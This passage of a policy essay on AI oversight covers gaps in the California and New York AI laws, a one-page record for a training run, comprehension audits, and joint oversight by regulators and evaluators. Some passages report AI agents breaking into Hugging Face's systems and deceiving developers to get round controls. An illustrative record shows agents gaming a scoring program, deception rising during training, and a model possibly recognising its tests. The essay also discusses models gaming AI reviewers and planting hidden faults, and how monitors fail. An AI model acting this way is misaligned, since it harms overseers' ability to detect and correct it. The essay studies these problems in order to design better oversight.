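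The rules on internal use are weaker than they look. California and New York require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. On a literal reading, a company that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to send, though its framework must explain how it assesses such risks. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". In California, the company can choose a different reasonable reporting schedule, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to one. EU law is also ambiguous. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use, although the code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself.

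The transparency report requirement has a larger gap. Both American laws require a report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Neither law would have required one for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Even the break-in might not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under either law. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents might have met that description, but the company's lawyers could have argued otherwise. A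 duty to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent to another organisation's systems would be much clearer.

The penalties also give companies an incentive to make vague promises. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the promises in it. A company that makes precise promises is therefore easier to fine than one that makes vague ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

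Regulators need staff to read what companies send. Governor Kathy Hochul did not announce the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office until September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office's registration portal opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, so it may grow. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports securely through an existing financial regulation platform, which would spare each state from collecting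 the same information.

New York's regulator could also fill some of the gaps. Legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors from the bill, but the regulator may consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A one-page record for each large training run would be a reasonable place to start.

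### One training run on one page

The following record is an illustration, and its company, run and numbers are invented. The run is a period of reinforcement learning on a model the company has pre-trained.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve performance on long software tasks; internal research use only for now |
| Computing planned | 45,000 chips for 60 days, about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, on top of 2 × 10^26 in pre-training |
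| Expected capability | 55–65% on the internal coding test; current model scores 48% |
| Stop if | An agent reaches a system outside its test environment; deception exceeds 2% in a test of 1,000 tasks; or the coding score passes 70% |
| Approved, 6 January | Head of research. Chief risk officer agreed but wanted a 1% limit on deception |
| Change, day 21 | Added 3,000 coding tasks, a third of them written by the current model |
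| Deception tests | Day 15: 4 of 1,000. Day 30: 11. Day 45: 26 |
| Anomaly, day 38 | Agents' searches for hidden files rose from 3 to 31 a week. Engineer logged it; no action |
| Decision, day 45 | Stopped the run. In 212 of the tasks added on day 21, the scoring program rewarded agents for finding hidden answers. Removed them and restarted from the day-30 checkpoint |
| Computing used | 75 days, about 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
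| Final tests | Deception: 7 of 1,000. Coding: 63% |
| Dissent | One tester thinks the model may now recognise the test, and wants two more weeks of testing. Head of research allowed limited use while testing continues |
| Internal use, from 2 April | 400 staff. Agents may propose code changes, but a person must approve them. Software monitors every session; people read 2% |
| Research done by AI | Agents led 35% of the research tasks in this run |

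The stopping condition worked as intended on day 45. A result of 26 in 1,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true deception rate from about 1.8% to 3.8%. A team that wanted to continue could therefore have argued that the true rate was still below 2%. The plan prevented that argument by setting the limit on the measured rate. The chief risk officer's lower limit would have stopped the run on day 30, which the company can consider when it plans the next run.

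An outsider could also use the record to find a mistake. The faulty tasks entered training on day 21, but the company restarted from the day-30 checkpoint, which had already been trained on them for nine days. Deception had almost tripled by then. An evaluator would ask why the company had not gone back to a checkpoint from before day 21, and whether the low final score meant the model had stopped deceiving people or, as the tester feared, had learned to recognise the test. Someone who saw only the final 0.7% in a system card would have no reason to ask either question.

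Different readers would get different amounts of this. The head of research needs the whole page, and an embedded evaluator needs the page and the logs behind it. The regulator could receive the page without details of the scoring program. The public could learn that the company stopped the run after a checkpoint exceeded its limit for deception, what it changed, and how the final tests turned out. The public could also learn that a tester disagreed with the decision to begin internal use.

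### Omissions, leaks and paperwork

A company writes its own records and can leave out anything embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to confirm what a report contains, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written claim can count against them if it later proves false. That seems optimistic, because someone has to discover that the claim is false, and the company often holds the only evidence.

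Time-stamped logs can show whether anyone has changed a record after it was made. At the end of each day, software can compute a hash of the log, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. The company gives the hash to an outside body without revealing the log's contents. Years later, an investigator can compute the hash again and check that it matches the original. This can reveal later changes, but it can't detect entries that were false when written or events that nobody logged.

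The company could make omissions visible by numbering every training run and planned test in advance and depositing the list in the same way. A missing test would then leave a gap in the numbering. Auditors could compare the list with records of the computing power used to look for runs the company never numbered.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter. But these provisions might not cover an ordinary engineer, who would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Davis Polk notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

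Records can leak secrets, and the risk is greater for some than for others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment methods, which a company can usually describe without revealing a weakness, from specific safeguards, whose details could help someone evade them. Delaney and colleagues would put information about malicious insiders in a confidential annex, because describing how a company monitors its staff also shows insiders how to avoid detection. They add that a misbehaving AI system might read published reports, so a company should consider what its own models could learn from them.

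Tiered access deals with most of this by giving the public a summary, giving the regulator a fuller report, and letting evaluators read the raw records on the company's own machines. A short delay before publication can also help. A company might tell regulators at once which models it had built from which, and publish this when competitors could no longer gain much from it. Tiering also leaves the public with less information. Both American laws exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, and the public will get only anonymised totals for incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

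Redaction is less harmful when readers can see it. Both states let companies remove information from published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves the evidence for an investigation. But the company decides what is necessary, and neither law's redaction rules assign anyone to check. A regulator could read a random sample of the full texts each year and publish how often it disagreed with the redactions.

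The objection that paperwork displaces judgment is harder to answer, because more documentation can make the problem worse. Staff who have to complete a form before every experiment will learn which answers get approval. Charnock and colleagues accept that frequent reporting could lead companies to rush, and they do not estimate how much staff time their proposals would take. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company makes its first inventory of internal models. A court might also order a company to hand over written dissent, so lawyers may advise staff to raise their doubts aloud instead, which would remove the most useful part of the record.

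Delaney and colleagues reduce the reporting burden somewhat by making the length of a report depend on how much the risk has changed, and by letting companies reuse recent tests that are still valid. Companies can reduce it further by having software record routine information, such as settings, test scores and permissions, so that people write only what software cannot supply: why they made a decision, what worried them and what would change their minds. Internal auditors could check once a year which fields anyone had used in a decision or an investigation, and recommend dropping the rest.

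## Whether staff understand research done by AI

An engineer can record the reasons for a decision only if they understood what they were deciding. Supervision also depends on some responsible person understanding the work. It was fairly safe to assume this when people wrote the code and ran the experiments, but it is less safe now that AI agents do much of both.

### Approving, reviewing and understanding

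*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield (October 2026), proposes a way to test staff understanding. In one of its fictional examples, a team of five builds a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents write about 70% of the program. One piece of code sets the rule for scoring a training run that stops before the program finishes measuring it.

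An engineer with the authority to approve AI-written code can accept it into the program with one click. Reviewing the code means reading it, checking the tests and perhaps asking for corrections. An engineer who understands the code can also explain what it will do in cases the tests don't cover, why it does that, and what else depends on it.

In the example, the code replaces each missing result with the median for that measure across the completed runs. Suppose a run's score is the average of its marks for accuracy, reliability and safety, and three completed runs score 78, 80 and 82. A fourth run stops early with only an accuracy mark, which is 82. If the median marks for reliability and safety are 90 and 80, the fourth run scores 84 and ranks first, although nobody has measured its safety.

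The approval record would look the same whether an engineer approved this code without reading it or reviewed it and noticed only that it passes every test.

### Signs that understanding is declining

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but also says human code review has become a bottleneck.

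These figures measure how much work AI does. Staff might still understand all of that work, but the companies' definitions don't require them to. In tasks that Anthropic counts as led by Claude, a person supervises, corrects and approves the work but may not be able to explain the result.

Figures on how often people step in measure staff understanding more directly, though they are ambiguous. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so its researchers were still following much of the work. Anthropic's staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, which could mean that Claude is making fewer mistakes or that staff are noticing fewer of them.

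Some researchers say they now read little of the code themselves. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that staff have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

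Responsibility can become unclear too. Tang, of OpenAI's applied infrastructure team, told the online publication Every that anyone at the company can now use AI to build systems that depend on the company's shared data, and that her team takes them over when they fail. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," she said. These are the impressions of only a few people, and Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous, but these people have little obvious reason to exaggerate how poorly they follow their own work.

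The best experimental evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

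The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The biggest gap was on debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code goes wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that how people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four engineers who left all the coding to AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

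The experiment tested beginners on something they had learned minutes earlier. It suggests that the next generation of supervisors may never learn what their predecessors learned by writing code themselves. It does not show that experienced researchers forget what they know, or that they cannot supervise agents in a field they have worked in for years.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They compared the first three months of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. The table leaves out accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. Its last two rows are calculated from the monthly totals in the paper.

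| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 370 | 600 | 770 |

Among changes in which no AI was detected, people reviewed about the same share as before but left less than half as many comments per line. Comments per line fell mostly because the changes got longer. The changes grew by more than 60%, while the number of comments on each fell by only about a quarter. This is consistent with reviewers still looking at everything but having more to read in each change.

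The open-source data cannot show that AI caused the decline. Software detected AI in only 17% of changes by the end, and many of the others probably involved AI that left no trace. The gap in review rates also disappears when the projects are weighted by their number of contributors. A reviewer can understand code without commenting on it, and may have less to say if an automated reviewer has already caught the obvious faults. The figures for the 42 high-volume accounts are more worrying. People reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026, although the later figure is 44% among projects active throughout. Frontier companies keep their review data private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are doing better.

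### How a comprehension audit would work

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. Outside auditors would need long-term access to the company, though the company could also use its own auditors.

The auditors begin by learning how the company works, much as a new engineer would. They then follow its projects and choose a "contribution", which is a piece of work with one purpose, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. One contribution can consist of hundreds of code changes and agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much AI did.

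Auditors choose some contributions for their importance or signs of poor review, and others at random to track trends. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. If they find good evidence that staff understand the work, or little risk, they can drop the audit unless they chose the contribution at random. They must explain in writing why they dropped it.

Otherwise, they call the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at notice too short for anyone to learn the work from scratch. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors can also use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the work well enough to conduct the meeting and justify the grade themselves. They expect three depths of understanding:

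| Depth | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Detailed answers, including about unusual cases and failures |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | A good grasp of what the team found and how, and of any anomalies |
| Limited | Inside of the model and root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

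Someone on the team must be able to answer each important question, though no one person has to be able to answer them all. An answer counts only if someone on the team knew it when the team approved the work, so people have to say if they learned it later.

The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or those left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap means a failure. The team can correct errors in the draft report and appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team does not get extra time to study. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

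After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw the affected ones. The same halt applies if a team never turns up for its meeting. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to write these consequences into their safety frameworks in advance, and not to discipline anyone for failing.

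The team in their example would attract auditors' attention because it tripled its output while reviewers' comments per line fell. At the meeting, the team lead explains the design well, including why the program combines its measurements into one score. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the program excludes it. The auditor asks to see the code for this, and a colleague finds that it fills in the missing results instead. Nobody knows whether the program has ever promoted an unfinished run.

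The team passes on design but fails on how the code behaves, so it fails overall. The program can't promote any more models until the team finds out whether the program has already promoted an unfinished one, corrects the scoring and shows the auditors that it understands the code. The usual signs were good, since someone had reviewed every change and the code had passed its automated tests, and only a follow-up question exposed the gap in the team's understanding.

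### Whether the audits would find what matters

No frontier company has tried comprehension audits. Claude Fable drafted the example and Bodkin and colleagues edited it, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence that real auditors would ask the right question. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two outside auditors conduct 22 audits over three months, with no binding consequences. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting training the auditors and arranging access. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether this was because staff understood everything or because the audits were too weak.

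Random audits detect widespread ignorance well but often miss rare errors. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in a hundred would fail, the chance drops to 16%, and raising it to 90% would take about 230 audits. Auditors can do better by choosing work that looks risky, but a contribution that could cause a disaster may look ordinary.

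Staff may also prepare for the audit by having an agent write them a good briefing on their code overnight, with likely questions. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and a team that studies its work for an audit at least learns more about it. But the halt gives everyone a strong reason to hide gaps in their understanding, because even if managers never punish anyone, colleagues will know whose answer delayed the release.

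A harder limit is that nobody fully understands the models themselves. Developers don't design a model's specific behaviours; "you're sort of growing it", Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Regulators examine nuclear reactor operators, but reactors follow well-understood physics. An AI team could explain every line of its training code and pass its audit without knowing why the resulting model deceives people.

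A pass also does not mean that the research is right. In the other example, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first but admits this, so the team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want people to be honest about their mistakes, which is a good reason for the rule, but a reader who took the pass as an endorsement of the benchmark result would be misled.

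### Could automated review replace human understanding?

Some engineers would put the effort into better automated review. Decades ago, programmers stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce, and software did not become unsafe as a result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems already produce more code than people can check thoroughly, so software should help check it. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on all its internal code changes. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz reported that 80% of reactions to the reviewer were positive. According to an interview in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, it finds problems that OpenAI's best human reviewers would have needed hours to find, and staff were upset when it broke.

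Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This would have been an improvement, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have gone undetected.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler follows exact rules, while an agent has to guess what a vague request means. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still miss 10% if they miss the same faults. Trębacz's talk also raised the risks that developers would rely too much on the reviewer and that models would learn to game its checks.

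Neither supporters of automated review nor supporters of comprehension audits have produced the evidence their proposals need. For automated review to replace human understanding, its supporters would have to show that it reliably catches serious faults in real frontier research, including faults that a model has deliberately planted and hidden from a reviewer of the same kind. They would also have to show that people can tell when the reviewer is wrong. Supporters of comprehension audits have to show that teams which fail have more serious undetected faults than teams which pass, and that finding those faults is worth the delay.

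A company could test both claims by planting faults in a sample of contributions, running its automated reviewer on all of them, and auditing how well the responsible teams understand them. Until someone tries this, automated review is the only practical way to check most AI-written code. Human understanding is most important for the much smaller amount of code that determines what training rewards, what the monitors can access, and when a run must stop. An error there could weaken the checks on everything else, so a company that can run only a few comprehension audits should start with that code.

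## Joint oversight: who decides, who checks and who can stop

If an auditor finds that nobody understands a critical piece of training code, the finding achieves little unless someone stops the work that depends on it. The comprehension-audit proposal leaves that decision to the company, which would promise in its safety framework to halt. But the people who must keep that promise lose money when work stops, so there is a good case for sharing the decision with people who don't.

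Joint oversight is oversight by two or more bodies with different employers, each with its own information and a defined power. If the bodies had one employer, its chief executive could overrule them all. If they relied on the same information, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Their powers need defining because a company can truthfully claim to "work with" an outside body whose only power is to write to it.

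### Four powers

An overseer can have one or more of these powers:

- to advise, which means making recommendations that the company may ignore;
- to verify, which means obtaining evidence and reporting whether a claim is true;
- to veto, which means refusing permission for a planned step, such as a training run or a release;
- to stop work in an emergency, which means interrupting something already under way, quickly and on incomplete evidence.

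The power to veto a release and the power to make an emergency stop suit different people. A committee that meets once a month can veto a release, because the release waits for the meeting, but it is too slow for an emergency. For example, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers six days after taking down an internal service. An engineer on night duty could have stopped the tests within minutes, but shouldn't decide alone whether to resume them.

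Suppose a company invites five professors onto an advisory panel, briefs them every quarter and publishes their recommendations. The professors have other employers and a defined power, but this is not joint oversight because they have no independent source of information. If they could demand documents and question staff, the panel would be a weak form of joint oversight.

An auditor whom the company pays can qualify because it works for another firm, gathers its own evidence and has the power to verify. However, the fee weakens its independence, and it cannot stop anything. A regulator can have all four powers, but it would be using them with limited information if it knew only what companies chose to send it.

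### The White House accord

The best-known arrangement with several layers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Amodei), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman), Nvidia (Huang), xAI (Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits".

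| Layer | Wording | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" | Supervision by the company's own staff |
| Internal team | "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" | To verify, and to see that staff fix problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | "carry out independent assessments" of the same controls | To verify |
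| Independent board committee | "oversee and receive reports" from the other three | To see that the company fixes problems; no stated veto |

Only the outside auditor clearly has a different employer, and its task is narrow. A control can operate as intended and still be inadequate. OpenAI's monitoring software may have been working as intended in July 2026, but nobody had switched it on for the tests that led to the break-in. An auditor who kept strictly to the accord's wording could still have approved the software.

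The accord has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

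It still has some value. The signatories accepted that a company should not be the only judge of its own controls, and that checks should cover training as well as release. If they keep their word, each will have something close to an internal audit function, which no frontier company was publicly known to have for its training runs. But a company that breaks its word will face only embarrassment, unless a regulator can show that the promise deceived its customers or investors.

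### Licensed private regulators

Government could add penalties without doing the checking itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. Hadfield also worked on the comprehension-audit proposal, and Clark works at Anthropic.

The government would decide what result it wanted and license companies or nonprofits as private regulators if they showed they could achieve it. Each regulator would write the detailed rules for the developers that were its clients, inspect them and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. Developers could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To deter them from competing on leniency, the government would test their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

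Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license red-teaming companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to get much closer to making one of these weapons. The group would start with this general principle and add specific requirements as it learned.

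The proposal's main attraction is that private regulators could raise money and hire engineers more easily than a government can. They could also work across borders, because each country would license the regulators it trusted and a developer could choose one licensed in every country where it wanted to operate.

The scheme works best when results are easy to count. A government could revoke a regulator's licence if the self-driving cars it oversaw crashed too often. But biological attacks are so rare that there would probably be none under either a good regulator or a terrible one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical staff.

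They also warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. If five frontier developers shared three regulators, at least one regulator would depend on a single client and would have reason to hesitate before fining it. The model therefore looks more promising for the thousands of companies that use AI than for the few that develop frontier models.

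### Tests by governments and competitors

Governments can also test models themselves. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads this testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a wider system, in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a 30-day review would take up about a quarter of the time between releases, and a 90-day review most of it.

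Under direct licensing, a developer would need the government's permission to train or release a model and would have to make the case for going ahead. Officials would have to decide what evidence is good enough, which is difficult when evaluators doubt that their own methods would detect a serious risk. Small companies might struggle to afford the process, leaving the largest ones with less competition. The June order explicitly rules out treating its framework as a licensing requirement.

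Competitors can also test one another's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. A rival laboratory knows better than most outsiders where a model is likely to fail, and it has no commercial reason to overlook faults. But it may exaggerate them, or understate them if the other company will soon test its models in return. Neither company could veto the other's releases, and neither would want to show a competitor an unfinished model. Cross-testing therefore adds useful evidence about finished models but is a poor way to oversee development.

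### An international body

No national regulator can inspect every frontier company, because some are in the US and others are in China. An international body could in principle verify claims in both countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The agency's inspectors check countries' declarations and report violations, but they cannot shut down a reactor. An AI equivalent would probably have the same limits, since governments would be reluctant to give foreigners a veto over their leading companies.

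The immediate obstacle is political. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even friendlier governments would find it hard to agree on detailed common rules. Hadfield and Clark cite an effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. Countries might more easily agree to accept one another's test results.

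### Who can stop a model now

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market in an evening. Until then, it was unclear whether it could do so at all. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those in the US and Anthropic's own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to comply (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

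The department used export controls, laws designed to prevent foreign access to sensitive technology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the workaround as narrow and said the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could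 also find. The order gave no details, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

They also could not tell whether the government was acting only on safety grounds. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Some observers suspected the order was further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

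US officials helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but there was no set point at which the government had to either object to the release or accept it. A veto with a deadline might have spared Anthropic's customers an 18-day interruption.

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked for such a limit before a launch. About 20 partners got access at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the White House a list and received feedback, but could not share details of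 how officials chose.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given approval, saying that OpenAI did not need any (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That may be legally correct, but the government had just forced a competitor's best model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. Informal pressure of this kind works as a veto, but without the written reasons and right of appeal that should come with one.

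GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began the next day, and Nolan reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. The government had spent two weeks deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, but there is no sign that it was checking what OpenAI's own agents were doing. OpenAI itself stopped the work afterwards.

The executive order was supposed to establish a regular process for such reviews by 1 August. On 4 August, the White House discussed a draft framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, but had no plans to publish it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. The government has a reason to keep some test questions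 secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding which models qualify, who decides and what happens if a company declines.

### A court test for blocking a model

After the June suspension, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later circulated a draft bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

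A judge would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked. The suspension of Fable 5 would probably have failed the test, at least on Anthropic's account of the evidence. But an order against OpenAI's research model the day after it broke into Hugging Face would probably have failed too, because the harm was serious but not catastrophic. It is also hard to call a danger "imminent" when a model is gradually becoming more dangerous, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

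A better rule might separate an emergency stop from a lasting ban. A regulator could halt a specific activity for, say, 72 hours if it had reasonable suspicion and gave written reasons. To extend the halt, it would have to persuade a judge, in private if necessary, that the risk was serious and that a narrower measure would not be enough. The company would have to hand over the relevant records in the meantime. Regulators could still halt an activity by mistake, but the halt would be short unless a judge wrongly extended it.

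### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators from METR to bank examiners who work inside the banks they check. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners are there only because the government requires it. Another useful comparison is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

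| | METR at Anthropic | US bank examiners | US resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Anthropic invited them | Law | Law |
| Who pays them | METR, from donations | Government agency | Government agency |
| What they can see | What Anthropic agreed to | The bank's records; they can question officers under oath | The plant and its records, with immediate access |
| If the company refuses | They can say so publicly | Their agency can take enforcement action | Their agency can take enforcement action |
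| Who can stop the work | Anthropic | Regulators can order a bank to end unsafe practices | The commission can order a shutdown |

A nuclear inspector usually verifies and reports, and leaves it to the commission to order a shutdown. This division of roles would suit AI oversight, because an evaluator who works beside a research team every day has to get on with its members and may find it easier to report a problem than to halt their work.

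Karpf thinks this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the force of government behind it. He expects that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers around them will end up applying for jobs at the company. The pay gap is a real problem, but his conclusion goes too far. METR has found security flaws and corrected Anthropic's arguments without any legal power. However, it has no way to make the company act on a finding, or to remain if the company wants it to leave.

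Legal powers do not guarantee action either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies would therefore also need to specify which findings require a response, and by when.

### Why layers must not share blind spots

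Several layers of checking can be far better than one, but only if they miss different things. Suppose each of three layers misses 30% of serious problems, independently of the others. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 20% of problems are hidden from all three layers, perhaps because nobody logged them. If each layer still misses 30% of problems overall, it misses 12.5% of those that are not hidden (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Together the three layers miss about 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³). Anyone who tested the layers one at a time would find the same 30% miss rate in both cases, and might wrongly expect the system to catch more than 97% of problems.

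A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help, because about 20% of problems would still get past every layer. A much worse checker with its own source of information would help a lot more. If it missed half of all problems, independently of the other layers, the share that gets past every layer would fall to about 10%.

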